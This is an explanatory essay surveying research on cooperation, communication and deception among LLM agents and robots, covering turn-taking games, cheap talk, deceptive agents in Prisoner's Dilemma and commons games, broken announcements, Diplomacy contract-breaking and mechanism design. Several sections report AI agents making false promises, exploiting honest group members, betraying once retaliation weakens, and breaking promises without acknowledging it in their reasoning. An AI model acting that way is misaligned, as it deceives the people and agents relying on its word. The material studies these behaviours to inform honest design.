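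Prompting a model to predict its partner helps only if the prediction is right, and the training that makes models useful assistants may make them worse at predicting people. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well models predicted the choices of Akata and colleagues' 195 players before and after that training. The models predicted better before the training in 81 of 94 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the training teaches models to expect behaviour that people approve of, while real players retaliate and hold grudges.

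### What counts as taking turns

Buscemi and colleagues measured whether the two agents' choices matched, but a pair that went to the football every night would match perfectly without taking turns. Equal shares don't prove turn-taking either. One robot could have the charger all spring and the other all summer, and each would wait months for it.

Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, found this problem in groups of two to ten simple learning agents competing for one prize. The agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much each action is worth. They often scored above 0.9 out of 1 on the usual measure of fairness, which compares total rewards. But on six measures that reflect the order in which agents won, they did worse than agents acting at random, by as much as 92 per cent on one measure.

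Frequent switching can also be mistaken for turn-taking. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in several ten-round games. One of these, Snowdrift, resembles the charger with two sockets. Two yielders still get 3 each, but when only one agent takes, it gets 5 and the yielder gets 1, and two takers get nothing. Without messages, both agents changed their action every round in 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B agents. In 88 per cent of those pairs, however, they changed in step, both taking in one round and both yielding in the next. They earned an average of 1.5 each a round, half of what they would have earned by taking turns.

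Copies of one model may be especially prone to this, since whatever leads one to take is likely to lead the other to take too. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model in single-round games without communication. Several open-weight models beat the equilibrium benchmark in most two-player games but did worse than it in the Battle of the Sexes and in games where the players had to choose different actions. Lorè and colleagues could not rule out a simpler explanation for their own result, that the models tend to avoid repeating the last action they wrote down.

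### Planning beyond the next move

Predicting the next move was enough for GPT-4 to join a partner that was already alternating, because matching the partner brought an immediate reward. When taking brings the immediate reward instead, a robot has to look further ahead, because giving something up now is rewarded only if its partner yields later.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, tested this with two firms that decide each week whether to run a promotion. If they played for only one week, both would promote. Over many weeks they can do better by taking turns, with the threat of a two-week price war to deter either from promoting out of turn. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played the firms without exchanging messages. They played at least 200 rounds, after which the game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing each round.

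Kang compared three kinds of agent. The first chose an action directly, with the model's usual reasoning switched off. The second predicted the other firm's next move and then chose, as in Akata and colleagues' remedy. The third used the history to infer the other firm's strategy, simulated its own possible strategies against that strategy, and chose based on the results. All three received a description of the alternating agreement and a strong hint to expect the other firm to follow it. The table shows how often play followed the agreement in rounds 190 to 200, over 20 runs.

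| Agent | Payoffs known | Payoffs learned from noisy results |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses directly | 0% | 0% |
| Predicts the next move first | 0% | 3.6% |
| Infers the strategy and plans ahead | 100% | 75.9% |

The first two kinds of agent could not keep the agreement even though Kang had described it and told them to expect it. This fits a theorem in the same paper. Under its assumptions, agents that learn to predict only the next move end up close to an equilibrium of the single-round game, which here means both firms promote every week.

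The planning agents' perfect score depends on the hint, which gave them the belief in each other that the calculations above assume. The experiment therefore shows that they could act on such a belief, but not whether they would have formed it themselves. They also had a program to run the simulations for them, and a different model might need less help.

### Do messages help?

A robot could try to create the shared belief by proposing turns, but talking did not reliably help in tests with language models. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) describes repeated games of Battle of the Sexes played by GPT-4o agents and by Llama 4 Maverick agents. In some games, the agents exchanged one message each before every choice. Without messages, GPT-4o agents almost never matched at first but matched moderately often by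 the end of ten rounds. With messages, they improved only slightly and ended up matching less often than they did without them. Llama agents improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them.

The effect of messages differed between languages, which the averages don't show. Llama's agents earned as much or more with messages when they wrote in Vietnamese, but often did slightly better without them in English and Arabic. These results don't establish that messages do harm, because they varied widely from run to run and half the agents were instructed to be selfish. Perhaps the messages didn't help more because both agents announced their own favourite, which would leave the choice unsettled, as when two robots both announce that they are docking.

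Lorè and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they let each of their small models send one sentence before every round. Across all four games, agents changed their action in 18.9 per cent of rounds, down from 63.8 per cent without messages, and earned 0.4 to 1.0 more points per round, depending on the game. However, the messages moved pairs towards both yielding every round rather than taking turns. In Snowdrift, both yielding earns as much as alternating, but at the charger with two sockets it would give each robot 3 a day instead of a possible 4.

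### Loyalty and kept promises

Messages have also helped agents whose words describe what they are about to do. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, a preprint of a paper published in 2018, built a learning algorithm called S# (pronounced "S sharp") for repeated games with people and other programs. It works in a loop:

1. Before play begins, S# computes a set of strategies from the rules of the game and estimates the most that each could earn.
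2. It keeps those that could earn at least as much as it currently aims for. Where possible, it narrows them down to those that fit its partner's latest proposal.
3. It picks one, tells the partner about it using stock phrases, and follows it for several rounds.
4. It adjusts its aim according to what it earned, and starts again from step 2.

A partner's proposal can move S# only towards a strategy that S# already expects to earn enough, which gives it some protection against offers that sound better than they are.

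In the main study, 66 people played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Alternator Game against each other and against S#, without knowing whether their opponent was a person or S#. Mutual cooperation was twice as common when players could exchange messages, both between people and between people and S#. Messages also substantially raised S#'s earnings with people in a separate game, where two players had to learn to take turns at sharing out a set of blocks.

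Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did, and Crandall and colleagues attributed this to two behaviors. First, once S# and its partner had cooperated for a few rounds, S# rarely stopped cooperating. Many people did stop, and they almost always earned less as a result. Second, S# usually did what it said it would, because it chose its strategy first and generated its messages from that strategy. A sizable share of the people broke some of their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimated that if people had kept cooperating and kept their promises as reliably as S# did, they would have cooperated with each other almost as often as the two copies of S#.

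## Does talk help agents cooperate when some of them deceive?

Two copies of S# cooperated well partly because each kept its word. An unfamiliar agent might not, and messages that help honest agents coordinate could also help a dishonest one exploit them. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) compared games with and without messages when some agents were allowed to deceive. Messages hurt the deceivers when agents played in pairs but benefited them when four agents shared a resource.

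### How honest messages repair mistakes

In the paired game, two agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Each got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. A program reversed each agent's chosen action 10 per cent of the time, so neither agent could be sure whether its partner had defected on purpose. The program reversed at least one action in 19 per cent of rounds, or about six per game.

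All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small model from Google. Each had one of three roles, which its partner could not see:

- *Neutral* agents simply tried to earn as much as they could.
- *Benevolent* agents cared about their partner's payoff as much as their own and did not wish to deceive, but would defend themselves against exploitation.
- *Deceptive* agents cared more about their own payoff, and their prompt allowed them to mislead their partner if they thought it would help.

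In games with messages, each agent chose its action and then wrote one sentence, which its partner read before the next round. Every pairing of roles played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

Cooperation can collapse when agents cannot talk, as it did for one pair of neutral agents. One of them defected in round 6 to test the other. Each then responded to the other's last move, so one retaliated just as the other was trying to make peace. By round 20 both had given up, and they defected until the end. Two neutral agents that could talk also defected together in rounds 16 and 17, but one wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on. They returned to cooperation in round 18 and mostly kept it up.

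The same difference appeared across the games. After both players had defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 9 per cent of the time without messages and 22 per cent of the time with them. At those rates, the agent would take about eleven rounds on average to try cooperating again without messages, and fewer than five with them.

Forgiveness is safe only if a partner's messages say something about what it will do. Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured this as the amount by which a message reduces uncertainty about the sender's next action, given its last one:

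information = H(next action | last action) − H(next action | last action, message)

Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Messages from benevolent agents carried 0.50 bits of information about the sender's next action, those from neutral agents 0.49 and those from deceptive agents 0.02. If both actions had been equally likely beforehand, a listener with 0.50 bits could predict the action correctly about 89 per cent of the time, and one with 0.02 bits about 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Some of the gap may exist because deceptive agents defected most of the time, which left less uncertainty for any message to remove.

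Deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1 per cent for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. They made such promises in 89 per cent of the rounds where they defected and 75 per cent of the rounds where they cooperated. An agent that knew it was facing a deceiver should therefore have treated a promise to cooperate as slight evidence of defection.

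### Why deceivers lose in pairs

The table gives the average payoff per round when the agents could talk. For comparison, two agents that always meant to cooperate would average 2.89 despite the reversed actions, and two that always meant to defect would average 1.29.

| Agent's own role | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
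| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

A deceptive agent earned a little more than its neutral partner (1.69 versus 1.55), but much less than the 2.33 that two neutral agents earned from each other. Its partners soon stopped cooperating with it but could keep cooperating with everyone else.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues then calculated what would happen in a large population where successful roles spread. In this model, called *replicator dynamics*, a role's share of the population, *x*, changes at the rate

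*x* × (the role's average payoff − the population's average payoff)

If the three roles start out equally common, deceptive agents earn 1.59 on average and the whole population earns 1.82, so the deceptive share shrinks. It keeps shrinking whatever the mix, because deceptive agents earn the least against every kind of partner. They had a better chance of persisting without messages. In 26 per cent of 2,000 resamplings of those games, a population made up entirely of deceptive agents could resist newcomers.

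When agents could send messages, the population usually moved towards benevolent agents, but these were not the best partners. Two benevolent agents paired together averaged only 1.90. They retaliated readily, and even with messages they intended to cooperate in only a third of rounds. Benevolent agents spread because they scored slightly higher than neutral agents against each kind of partner, though the smallest margin, 0.01, could easily be due to chance.

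### Why a deceiver gains in a group

In each round of the second game, four agents each chose to harvest apples or clean up waste. Harvesters split the round's apples equally, and cleaners got none. Waste grew by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so two agents had to clean to stop it building up. The crop began to shrink once waste passed 15 units and would disappear at 100. Every agent could read all the messages.

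| Group | Single agent's payoff, silent | Single agent's payoff, with messages | Each of the others, silent | Each of the others, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 |

Messages nearly doubled what a lone deceiver earned among three benevolent agents. Deceivers pledged to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which they harvested. Benevolent agents did this 0.3 per cent of the time, and neutral agents never did.

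The deceiver profited because the other three agents cleaned more when messages were allowed. Without messages, each of the three cleaned in 62 or 63 per cent of rounds, or an average of slightly fewer than the two cleaners the group needed. With messages, they cleaned in 71 to 78 per cent of rounds, or an average of 2.1 to 2.3 cleaners per round. This was enough to keep the waste down without the deceiver's help, so the deceiver was free to harvest.

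The others had evidence, since their prompts listed what each agent had done in recent rounds, but they had no way to act on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that stops cooperating takes the benefit away from one partner, whereas here an agent that stops cleaning shrinks the crop for everybody, including itself. Economists call a benefit like this crop *non-excludable*. Tirapongprasert and colleagues add that no particular agent was responsible for exposing a lie told to the whole group.

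Agents that could reason further ahead might together have threatened to stop cleaning until the deceiver did its share. Stopping would have left them all worse off, but it was possible.

This exploitation does not show up in a group's total payoff. With a deceiver among three benevolent agents, messages raised the total from 10.18 to 11.27 a round, although each benevolent agent lost a third of its income. Groups without a deceiver earned less in total when they could talk, because they cleaned too much and left apples unpicked. Talk did help benevolent agents against a neutral newcomer, which harvested a good deal without messages but did not disguise its harvesting when it could send them.

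### What agents say when they mislead

A deceiver in the Prisoner's Dilemma has only two actions to lie about, but agents with more choices can mislead in less direct ways. In Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, twenty GPT-5-mini agents built industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural resource, and everyone lost if it ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that green industry would restore the resource.

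Agents could attack their neighbours and steal their industry. In some versions they could announce beforehand whom they would attack next, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 announcements with what followed and counted three kinds of lie:

- a *bluff*, where the agent announced an attack and then attacked nobody
- a *diversion*, where it announced one target and attacked another
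- a *backstab*, where it promised peace and then attacked

By this standard, 44 per cent of announcements were false without permission to lie, and 65 per cent were false when the prompt told agents they were allowed to lie. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17 to 34 per cent of all announcements. Backstabs stayed between 0.4 and 2 per cent, but this is also a share of all announcements, so it does not measure how many promises of peace the agents kept.

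The 44 per cent is not a rate of dishonesty in the sense used here. An agent that sincerely planned an attack, then called it off after seeing that its target had built up an army, would count as bluffing. The rise to 65 per cent is better evidence of deliberate deception, because only the permission had changed.

Announcements reduced the share of games in which the resource ran out from 40 to 7 per cent. But attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per game, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65 to 35 per cent. The resource may have lasted longer partly because fewer agents remained to use it. Without a record of how truthful each neighbour had been, the resource ran out in 13 per cent of games. When agents could see this record, the resource never ran out, though the overall rate of false announcements hardly changed.

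Agents can also mislead by being vague. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents play 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors kill crew members and the survivors vote to eject someone. Of the statements classed as deceptive, 91.2 per cent were *equivocation*, vague or evasive language that misleads without being clearly false, and only 2.2 per cent were outright falsehoods. Agents equivocated more in games with more ejections, when suspicion was presumably higher, but no form of deception reliably helped impostors win.

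The agents all used Llama 3.2, and another language model, Gemini, classified their statements. Gemini agreed with human judges on 86 per cent of a sample of 50 statements. But a weak model may produce vague statements simply because it has little to contribute, so these labels are poor evidence of a strategy. Talking more did not help the crews, which won more often when they ejected players, regardless of how many discussions they held or how long those lasted.

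### When people talk to a model

For comparison, Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied 234 people, most of whom played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-5.2. Each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round, and no program reversed anyone's actions. People cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds when they could not talk to the model. One chat before the game raised this to 84 per cent, and a chat before every round to 85 per cent.

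There was little lost cooperation for further chats to restore. GPT-5.2 began by cooperating in about 90 per cent of games or more, and in games with chat, the person defected first in over 80 per cent of breakdowns. The Gemma agents, by contrast, had to recover from an accidental defection every few rounds.

People who chatted before every round did at least as well with GPT-5.2 as with each other. Both players cooperated in 83 per cent of rounds when the partner was GPT-5.2 and in 69 per cent when it was a person, though this gap narrowed with experience.

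Players kept promises of the form "I'll cooperate as long as you do" in 94 to 98 per cent of the cases that tested them, but carried out only half of their threats to punish defection. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this to the human participants, but their figures cover both the humans and GPT-5.2. When chat was available every round, people made a threat in only 1.6 per cent of their 849 chat turns, or about 14 times, yet 108 threats were tested, so most of those must have been GPT-5.2's. The result is therefore mainly evidence that the model's promises were reliable and its threats were not. Nobody had told the model to deceive, so the experiment shows how well talk works with a mostly cooperative partner, but not how people would cope with a dishonest one.

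### Shunning and sanctioning

An agent has more reason to keep a promise if breaking it has consequences. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind compared two kinds of consequence in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022). In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate, then reveal their moves all at once, and the rules don't hold them to what they agreed. The agents in the study negotiated with formal contracts instead of natural language. Depending on the version, a contract either committed two players to peace for a turn or specified both players' exact moves.

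The agents simulated the next turn under many possible contracts and looked for those that helped both sides. For exact moves, they favoured the contract that maximized

(A's gain over having no deal) × (B's gain over having no deal)

The *Nash bargaining solution* favours deals that leave neither side with too little. When every agent kept its contracts, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not.

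The researchers then introduced agents that signed contracts and broke them. The more sophisticated ones chose their best move assuming their partner would keep the deal. They won two or three times as often as the agents that always kept their word.

One defence was *shunning*. After a breach, the victim refused all further deals with that player for the rest of the game. The other was *sanctioning*, where the victim actively tried to harm the deviator. Instead of maximizing its own chance of winning, it chose the move with the highest value of

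own chance of winning − deviator's chance of winning

Suppose one move would give the victim and the deviator each a 20 per cent chance of winning, and another would give the victim 18 per cent and the deviator 10. If the victim is a shunning agent, it takes the first move because its own chance is higher. A sanctioning agent subtracts the deviator's chance from its own, which gives 0 for the first move and 8 percentage points for the second. It therefore takes the second, lowering its own chance by two points to lower the deviator's by ten.

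Shunning greatly reduced the advantage of breaking contracts but did not always remove it. Sanctioning worked better, and when most players were sanctioning agents, they won more often than deviators.

Kramár and colleagues next tuned a deviator to play against six sanctioning agents. It behaved honestly until the immediate gain from a breach was large enough and the others' ability to retaliate was small enough. This *learned deviator* kept 99.8 per cent of its peace contracts and 99.7 per cent of those specifying exact moves. It usually broke contracts late, on average around turn 82 in the peace version, where games lasted about 101 turns. It won only 1.7 per cent more often than the sanctioning agents in the peace version and 1.0 per cent more often in the exact-move version.

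Sanctions made the agent keep its word almost all the time, but they did not make it inclined to be honest. The warning sign before its betrayal was that the other agents were becoming less able to retaliate, which its record did not show.

Sanctioning also takes effort, which an agent can save by leaving the punishment to others, much as it can leave the cleaning to others in the apple game. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was close to stable but not entirely so, since its members might gain by breaking contracts or by no longer punishing. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest that repeated games against the same opponents or a reputation system may be needed to keep cooperation from eroding.

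The distinction matters for the apple game because shunning does not work there. The deceiver would still eat the apples if the others ignored everything it wrote. They would need a sanction aimed at the deceiver alone, such as a fine or a ban on harvesting. With messages, a deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 a round, while a neutral agent in the same position earned 1.50. By that comparison, fines would have to average more than 5.63 a round to make deception unprofitable. If the group caught the deceiver only half the time, each fine would have to be more than 11.26.

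Harsh sanctions are also easier to justify in Diplomacy, where contracts are precise and everyone sees the moves. In the noisy Prisoner's Dilemma, where each action has a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, an agent that always tries to cooperate has only a 4 per cent chance of getting through 30 rounds without an accidental defection (0.9³⁰). A partner that punished the first defection for the rest of the game would almost always end up punishing an honest agent. Partners therefore have to tolerate some defections, and deceivers will try to pass off theirs as accidents.

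### Assigned roles and small models

The deceptive Gemma agents had a prompt that invited them to mislead, so their 84 per cent does not measure how often agents deceive of their own accord. The neutral agents' 1.1 per cent also does not show that agents without such a prompt are honest. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave no agent a deceptive role and found that the same model could be highly reliable in one game and almost wholly unreliable in another.

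The agents played in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round they made a private plan, announced an action and then acted. Across three larger models and six games, the share of announcements that agents broke ranged from zero to 98.6 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort anyone made, and Llama 4 Maverick broke the most in a game about avoiding a crowded bar.

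In one of the games, five diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 to the diner and adds 2 to the bill, while an expensive one is worth 10 and adds 8. Choosing the expensive dish raises a diner's enjoyment by 5 but its share of the bill by only 1.2, so each is tempted to order it. If all five do, each ends up with 2 instead of the 3 they would get if they all ordered the cheap dish.

Five copies of GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent of their announcements in this game and all ordered the expensive dish, although the same model's promises had been very reliable with human partners. One difference among several between the games is that a diner cannot stop cooperating with a single cheat without also stopping with everyone else. A high rate of broken announcements does not by itself mean that anyone has been exploited. Llama agents broke 98.4 per cent of theirs and still earned almost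 3 each, because they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one.

Mixing the models did lead to exploitation. Llama tended to treat the others' announcements as commitments, whereas GPT and Claude treated them as non-binding. A lone Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round, while they earned 2.62 each. Letting it announce last, after hearing everyone else, made things slightly worse.

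The outcome was different when a single Claude agent was placed among GPT agents. In the first round, about 90 per cent of the agents' announcements were false promises to order cheaply. By the fourth, all of them truthfully said they would order the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, but they still did not cooperate, and their payoffs stayed at 2.

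Models that break their word do not always plan to, or at least do not always write the plan down. In Shi and colleagues' worst cases, over 90 per cent of broken announcements were already lies in the private plan. But *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in single-round games and found that most models, when they broke a promise, usually did not acknowledge it in their reasoning. The models broke promises in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, but the researchers had assigned the promises, so a model might have been correcting an announcement it would never have made. Models took 73 per cent of the chances to gain by breaking a promise without hurting the group, and 38 per cent of the chances to gain at the group's expense.

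The deceptive Gemma agents' written reasoning did not reveal their deception either. A simple text classifier could not distinguish promises the agents chose to break from those broken accidentally because an action was reversed. A classifier that used the network's internal activity separated the two perfectly, but that activity came from the point where the model was stating its action, so the classifier may have detected the choice to defect rather than an intention to deceive. The comparison also included only 25 accidents among its 1,261 cases.

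Training can make small models somewhat harder to mislead. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated 150 agents trying to cross New York while 100 others tried to lure them past billboards. All of them ran on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Over ten rounds of training, the share of travellers that reached their destination rose from 46.0 to 57.3 per cent. Even in the safest round, 70.7 per cent passed a billboard, although agents rejected over 90 per cent of the bad directions when they heard them. Some may have given in to later suggestions, and others may have passed a billboard without being lured there, since the measure counts every visit.

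## Should agents stay honest when a lie would pay?

Records, sanctions and training can all reduce what an agent gains by lying, but some lies will still benefit it. Designers have to decide whether their agents should tell those lies.

### Lying whenever it pays

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee accepted that a rational agent lies when lying raises its expected utility. On this view, a designer who forbids an agent to lie gives up some of the payoff the agent could have earned.

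The main objection is that lies destroy the value of later messages. Suppose a lie gains a robot 5 points today. It will send one true message a day from tomorrow, each worth 3 points if others believe it and nothing if they don't. With a discount factor of 0.9, those messages are worth

3 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 27

If nobody would ever believe the robot again after it was caught, it benefits from the lie only when the chance of being caught is below 5/27, or about 19 per cent.

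A defender of rational lying can accept this, since the calculation already includes the lost messages. But the calculation leaves out what other agents lose. If a thousand robots run the same model, one robot's lie may make listeners doubt them all, and the liar bears only a small part of the loss. The calculation also doesn't protect against lying near the end of a relationship, when few messages remain to lose. The deviator in Diplomacy that kept almost all its contracts and broke the rest late in the game was acting on this sort of reasoning.

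### Rules that make honesty pay

Designers who cannot control each other's agents may still be able to agree on rules for how those agents interact. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991), in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, showed that when negotiating agents have incomplete information, some lies benefit the agents that tell them. They then looked for rules that would remove this benefit.

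This example adapts one of their cases from postmen to delivery robots. Two robots start from a depot on a circular road 8 units long. The first has a parcel for a stop 1 unit from the depot and another for a stop 3 units away in the other direction. The second has a parcel for the stop opposite the depot. Working alone, each would travel 8 units, but either could deliver all three parcels in one lap. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide which one drives the lap, so each travels 4 units on average.

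Suppose the first robot hides the parcel for the nearer stop. The first robot's declared delivery takes only 6 units, so it can refuse a lap of 8. The second robot has to travel 8 units anyway, so it takes both declared parcels. The first robot delivers the hidden one and travels 2 units instead of 4.

A different rule removes this advantage. The robots must always toss a weighted coin for the whole declared job, with the weight that maximizes the product of their gains. If *p* is the first robot's chance of doing the lap, its apparent gain is 6 − 8*p* and the second robot's is 8*p*. The product is largest when *p* is 3/8. But when the first robot escapes the lap, it still has to deliver the hidden parcel, so it travels

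(3/8 × 8) + (5/8 × 2) = 4.25

units on average, slightly more than if it had been honest.

Other lies can still benefit an agent under this rule. A robot might claim to have a parcel that doesn't exist, though it risks exposure if it has to hand the parcel over. It can avoid that risk if it can produce a real parcel on demand. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that the weighted coin removes the incentive for all these lies when adding a task to a list never creates more extra work than adding it to a shorter list contained in the first. Queries to a shared database meet this condition, but deliveries on roads with loops may not.

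### The revelation principle

A *second-price auction* is a simpler example of rules that reward honesty. Three robots bid for an hour at the charger, which is worth 9 points to the first, 6 to the second and 4 to the third. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

If all three bid honestly, the first robot wins, pays 6 and gains 3. It would pay the same if it bid 7 or 20, and it would lose the hour if it bid 5. If the second robot bid 10 to win, it would pay 9 for an hour worth 6 to it. Lying can't help because a robot's bid determines whether it wins, but not what it pays.

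If the winner paid its own bid instead, the first robot would gain nothing by honestly bidding 9. Its best bid would be just over 6, but it doesn't know what the others will bid. If it guessed too low, the charger would go to a robot that needed it less.

The *revelation principle* generalizes the idea. If a designer can achieve an outcome in equilibrium with one set of rules, she can also achieve it with rules that ask agents for their private information and give them no reason to misreport it. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* explains this by imagining an extra layer of software that receives each agent's report and acts strategically on the agent's behalf.

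Suppose two robots bid for an hour at the charger. The hour is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points to each robot, and the winner pays its own bid. In equilibrium, each robot bids half of what the hour is worth to it. The designer can add a program that takes each robot's report of its true value and bids half the reported amount. The table shows the results for a robot that values the hour at 80 points.

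| Value reported to the program | Bid | Chance of winning | Gain if it wins | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 80 (the truth) | 40 | 80% | 40 | 32 |
| 100 | 50 | 100% | 30 | 30 |

The robot does best by telling the truth because the program already does the shading for it.

The revelation principle guarantees only that honesty is an equilibrium, and there may be others. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each hold a private fact, and each loses a point if one tells the truth and the other lies. Neither has a reason to change if both are honest or if both lie. A designer who always relies on the principle is therefore assuming that agents will settle on the equilibrium she likes best.

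The designer can remove the bad equilibrium by adding a third message that always pays better than lying. Once nobody lies, honesty pays better than the third message. Payments can also make honesty the only equilibrium, at almost no expected loss to the designer. Whitmeyer proves this for agents whose private facts are independent and affect only their own payoffs. The proof puts no limit on payments and relies on making some of them very large, so robots with small budgets might be unable to afford them.

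Honest reporting can also take too much work. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) points out that the principle fails when sending all of an agent's private information takes more computation than it is worth.

A less obvious problem with partial checks is that a designer can sometimes get the result she wants only if some agents lie. Suppose a meter catches any robot that misstates its battery level by more than five percentage points. The designer wants to charge robots at 10 or 15 per cent, but not at 20, and every robot wants to charge. If she charges those that report 15, robots at 20 will report 15 as well. If she charges only those that report 10, robots at 15 can report 10 without being caught, but robots at 20 can't. This charges exactly the robots she wanted to charge, which no rule that keeps every robot honest could do.

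In the setting studied in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021), the revelation principle holds only if, whenever an agent of type A can pass for B and B can pass for C, A can also pass for C. When this condition fails, finding the best rules is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that more capable agents may overcome some of the computational limits on truthful rules.

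More computing power won't enforce the rules, though. In the auction, an operator could invent a bid of 8 and charge the winner 8 points instead of 6, and the winner couldn't tell without seeing the other bids. The robots therefore have to trust the operator, even though they no longer need to trust each other's bids. The auction also needs an operator in the first place, and robots that meet in a corridor may not have one.

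### Honesty as a rule of the language

A designer can instead require honesty even when a lie would benefit the agent. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002) did this in its standard for messages between programs. Agent *i* may "inform" agent *j* of a statement φ only if *i* believes φ, wants *j* to believe it, and does not think *j* already has a view on whether it is true.

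The standard entitles *j* to conclude that *i* believes φ. Whether *j* should also believe φ depends on how far it trusts *i*'s sincerity and reliability. These claims are in some tension, since *j* would not need to judge *i*'s sincerity if it could count on every agent to follow the standard. But the standard concerns what *i* believes, which *j* usually cannot inspect.

Sakama and colleagues quote a criticism that Arcol, an agent language with the same rule, is unsuitable for electronic commerce and negotiation because it lets agents assume that others are sincere when they may not be. FIPA also recognized in a footnote that an agent might be insincere to protect confidential information, but left such cases outside the standard. It did allow agents to refuse to answer instead.

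### Who would judge a falsehood?

Evans and colleagues, who preferred truthfulness to honesty as a standard, proposed that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. A judge would consider what information the system had, what AI systems of the day could understand, and how much certainty the subject requires, but not the system's motive.

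Suppose a robot reports that the east corridor is clear, but someone has just put crates there. The robot is probably negligent if it had seen the crates or was repeating a report from last week. It is not negligent if it had checked the corridor a minute earlier and corridors rarely change.

This approach is useful when several agents share the work of speaking. One robot in a fleet may see crates blocking a corridor while another, unaware of them, tells a competitor that the corridor is clear. The second robot is honest, like a company spokesperson whose colleagues have withheld the facts from her. A truthfulness standard could still hold the company responsible if its system as a whole should have avoided the falsehood.

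Evans and colleagues suggested two kinds of institution. Certification bodies would assess whether a system is reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies would rule on particular statements that someone had challenged. Industry could set these up itself, or governments could do so by law. Both kinds of body would need access to the evidence, such as the robot's camera records. Automated judges could help with the volume of messages, but would make mistakes of their own.

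Evans and colleagues warned that political interests might also capture the judges and use the standard for censorship or propaganda. To reduce the danger, they proposed that the standard target only egregious falsehoods, that AI systems stay free to offer unconventional theories, and that judges not tie themselves too closely to earlier rulings.

The standard would not catch every half-truth, but a listener could ask a truthful system a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would consider its last answer misleading. If the system declined to answer, the listener would at least know to be careful.

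A looser rule would permit some lies. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* argues that the ethics of a lie to a person depend on whether the situation invites trust, and that this varies with culture. If the same test applied between agents, a robot might be allowed to bluff about the highest price it would pay but not to lie about whether a corridor is blocked. Robots from different firms could easily disagree about which situations invite trust.

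### An honest agent need not be credulous

If only some agents follow a norm of honesty, the others can exploit them, as deceivers exploited the truth-tellers in Song and colleagues' simulation. But those truth-tellers were also credulous. An honest agent can still doubt what it hears and keep quiet about facts that others would exploit. These defences are not always enough, since the honest agents in the apple game would have needed a sanction as well.

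The word "trust" can obscure the difference between being honest and believing others. When two robots take turns at a charger, each yields as a favour and expects one in return, which is *reciprocal* trust. Believing a report involves *evidential* trust, like a robot's reliance on a thermometer. The robot isn't doing the thermometer a favour, and it should stop relying on it if the readings turn out to be wrong. Similarly, an agent should believe another agent's report as far as the speaker's record and incentives make it likely to be true, however generous or unhelpful the speaker has been in other ways.

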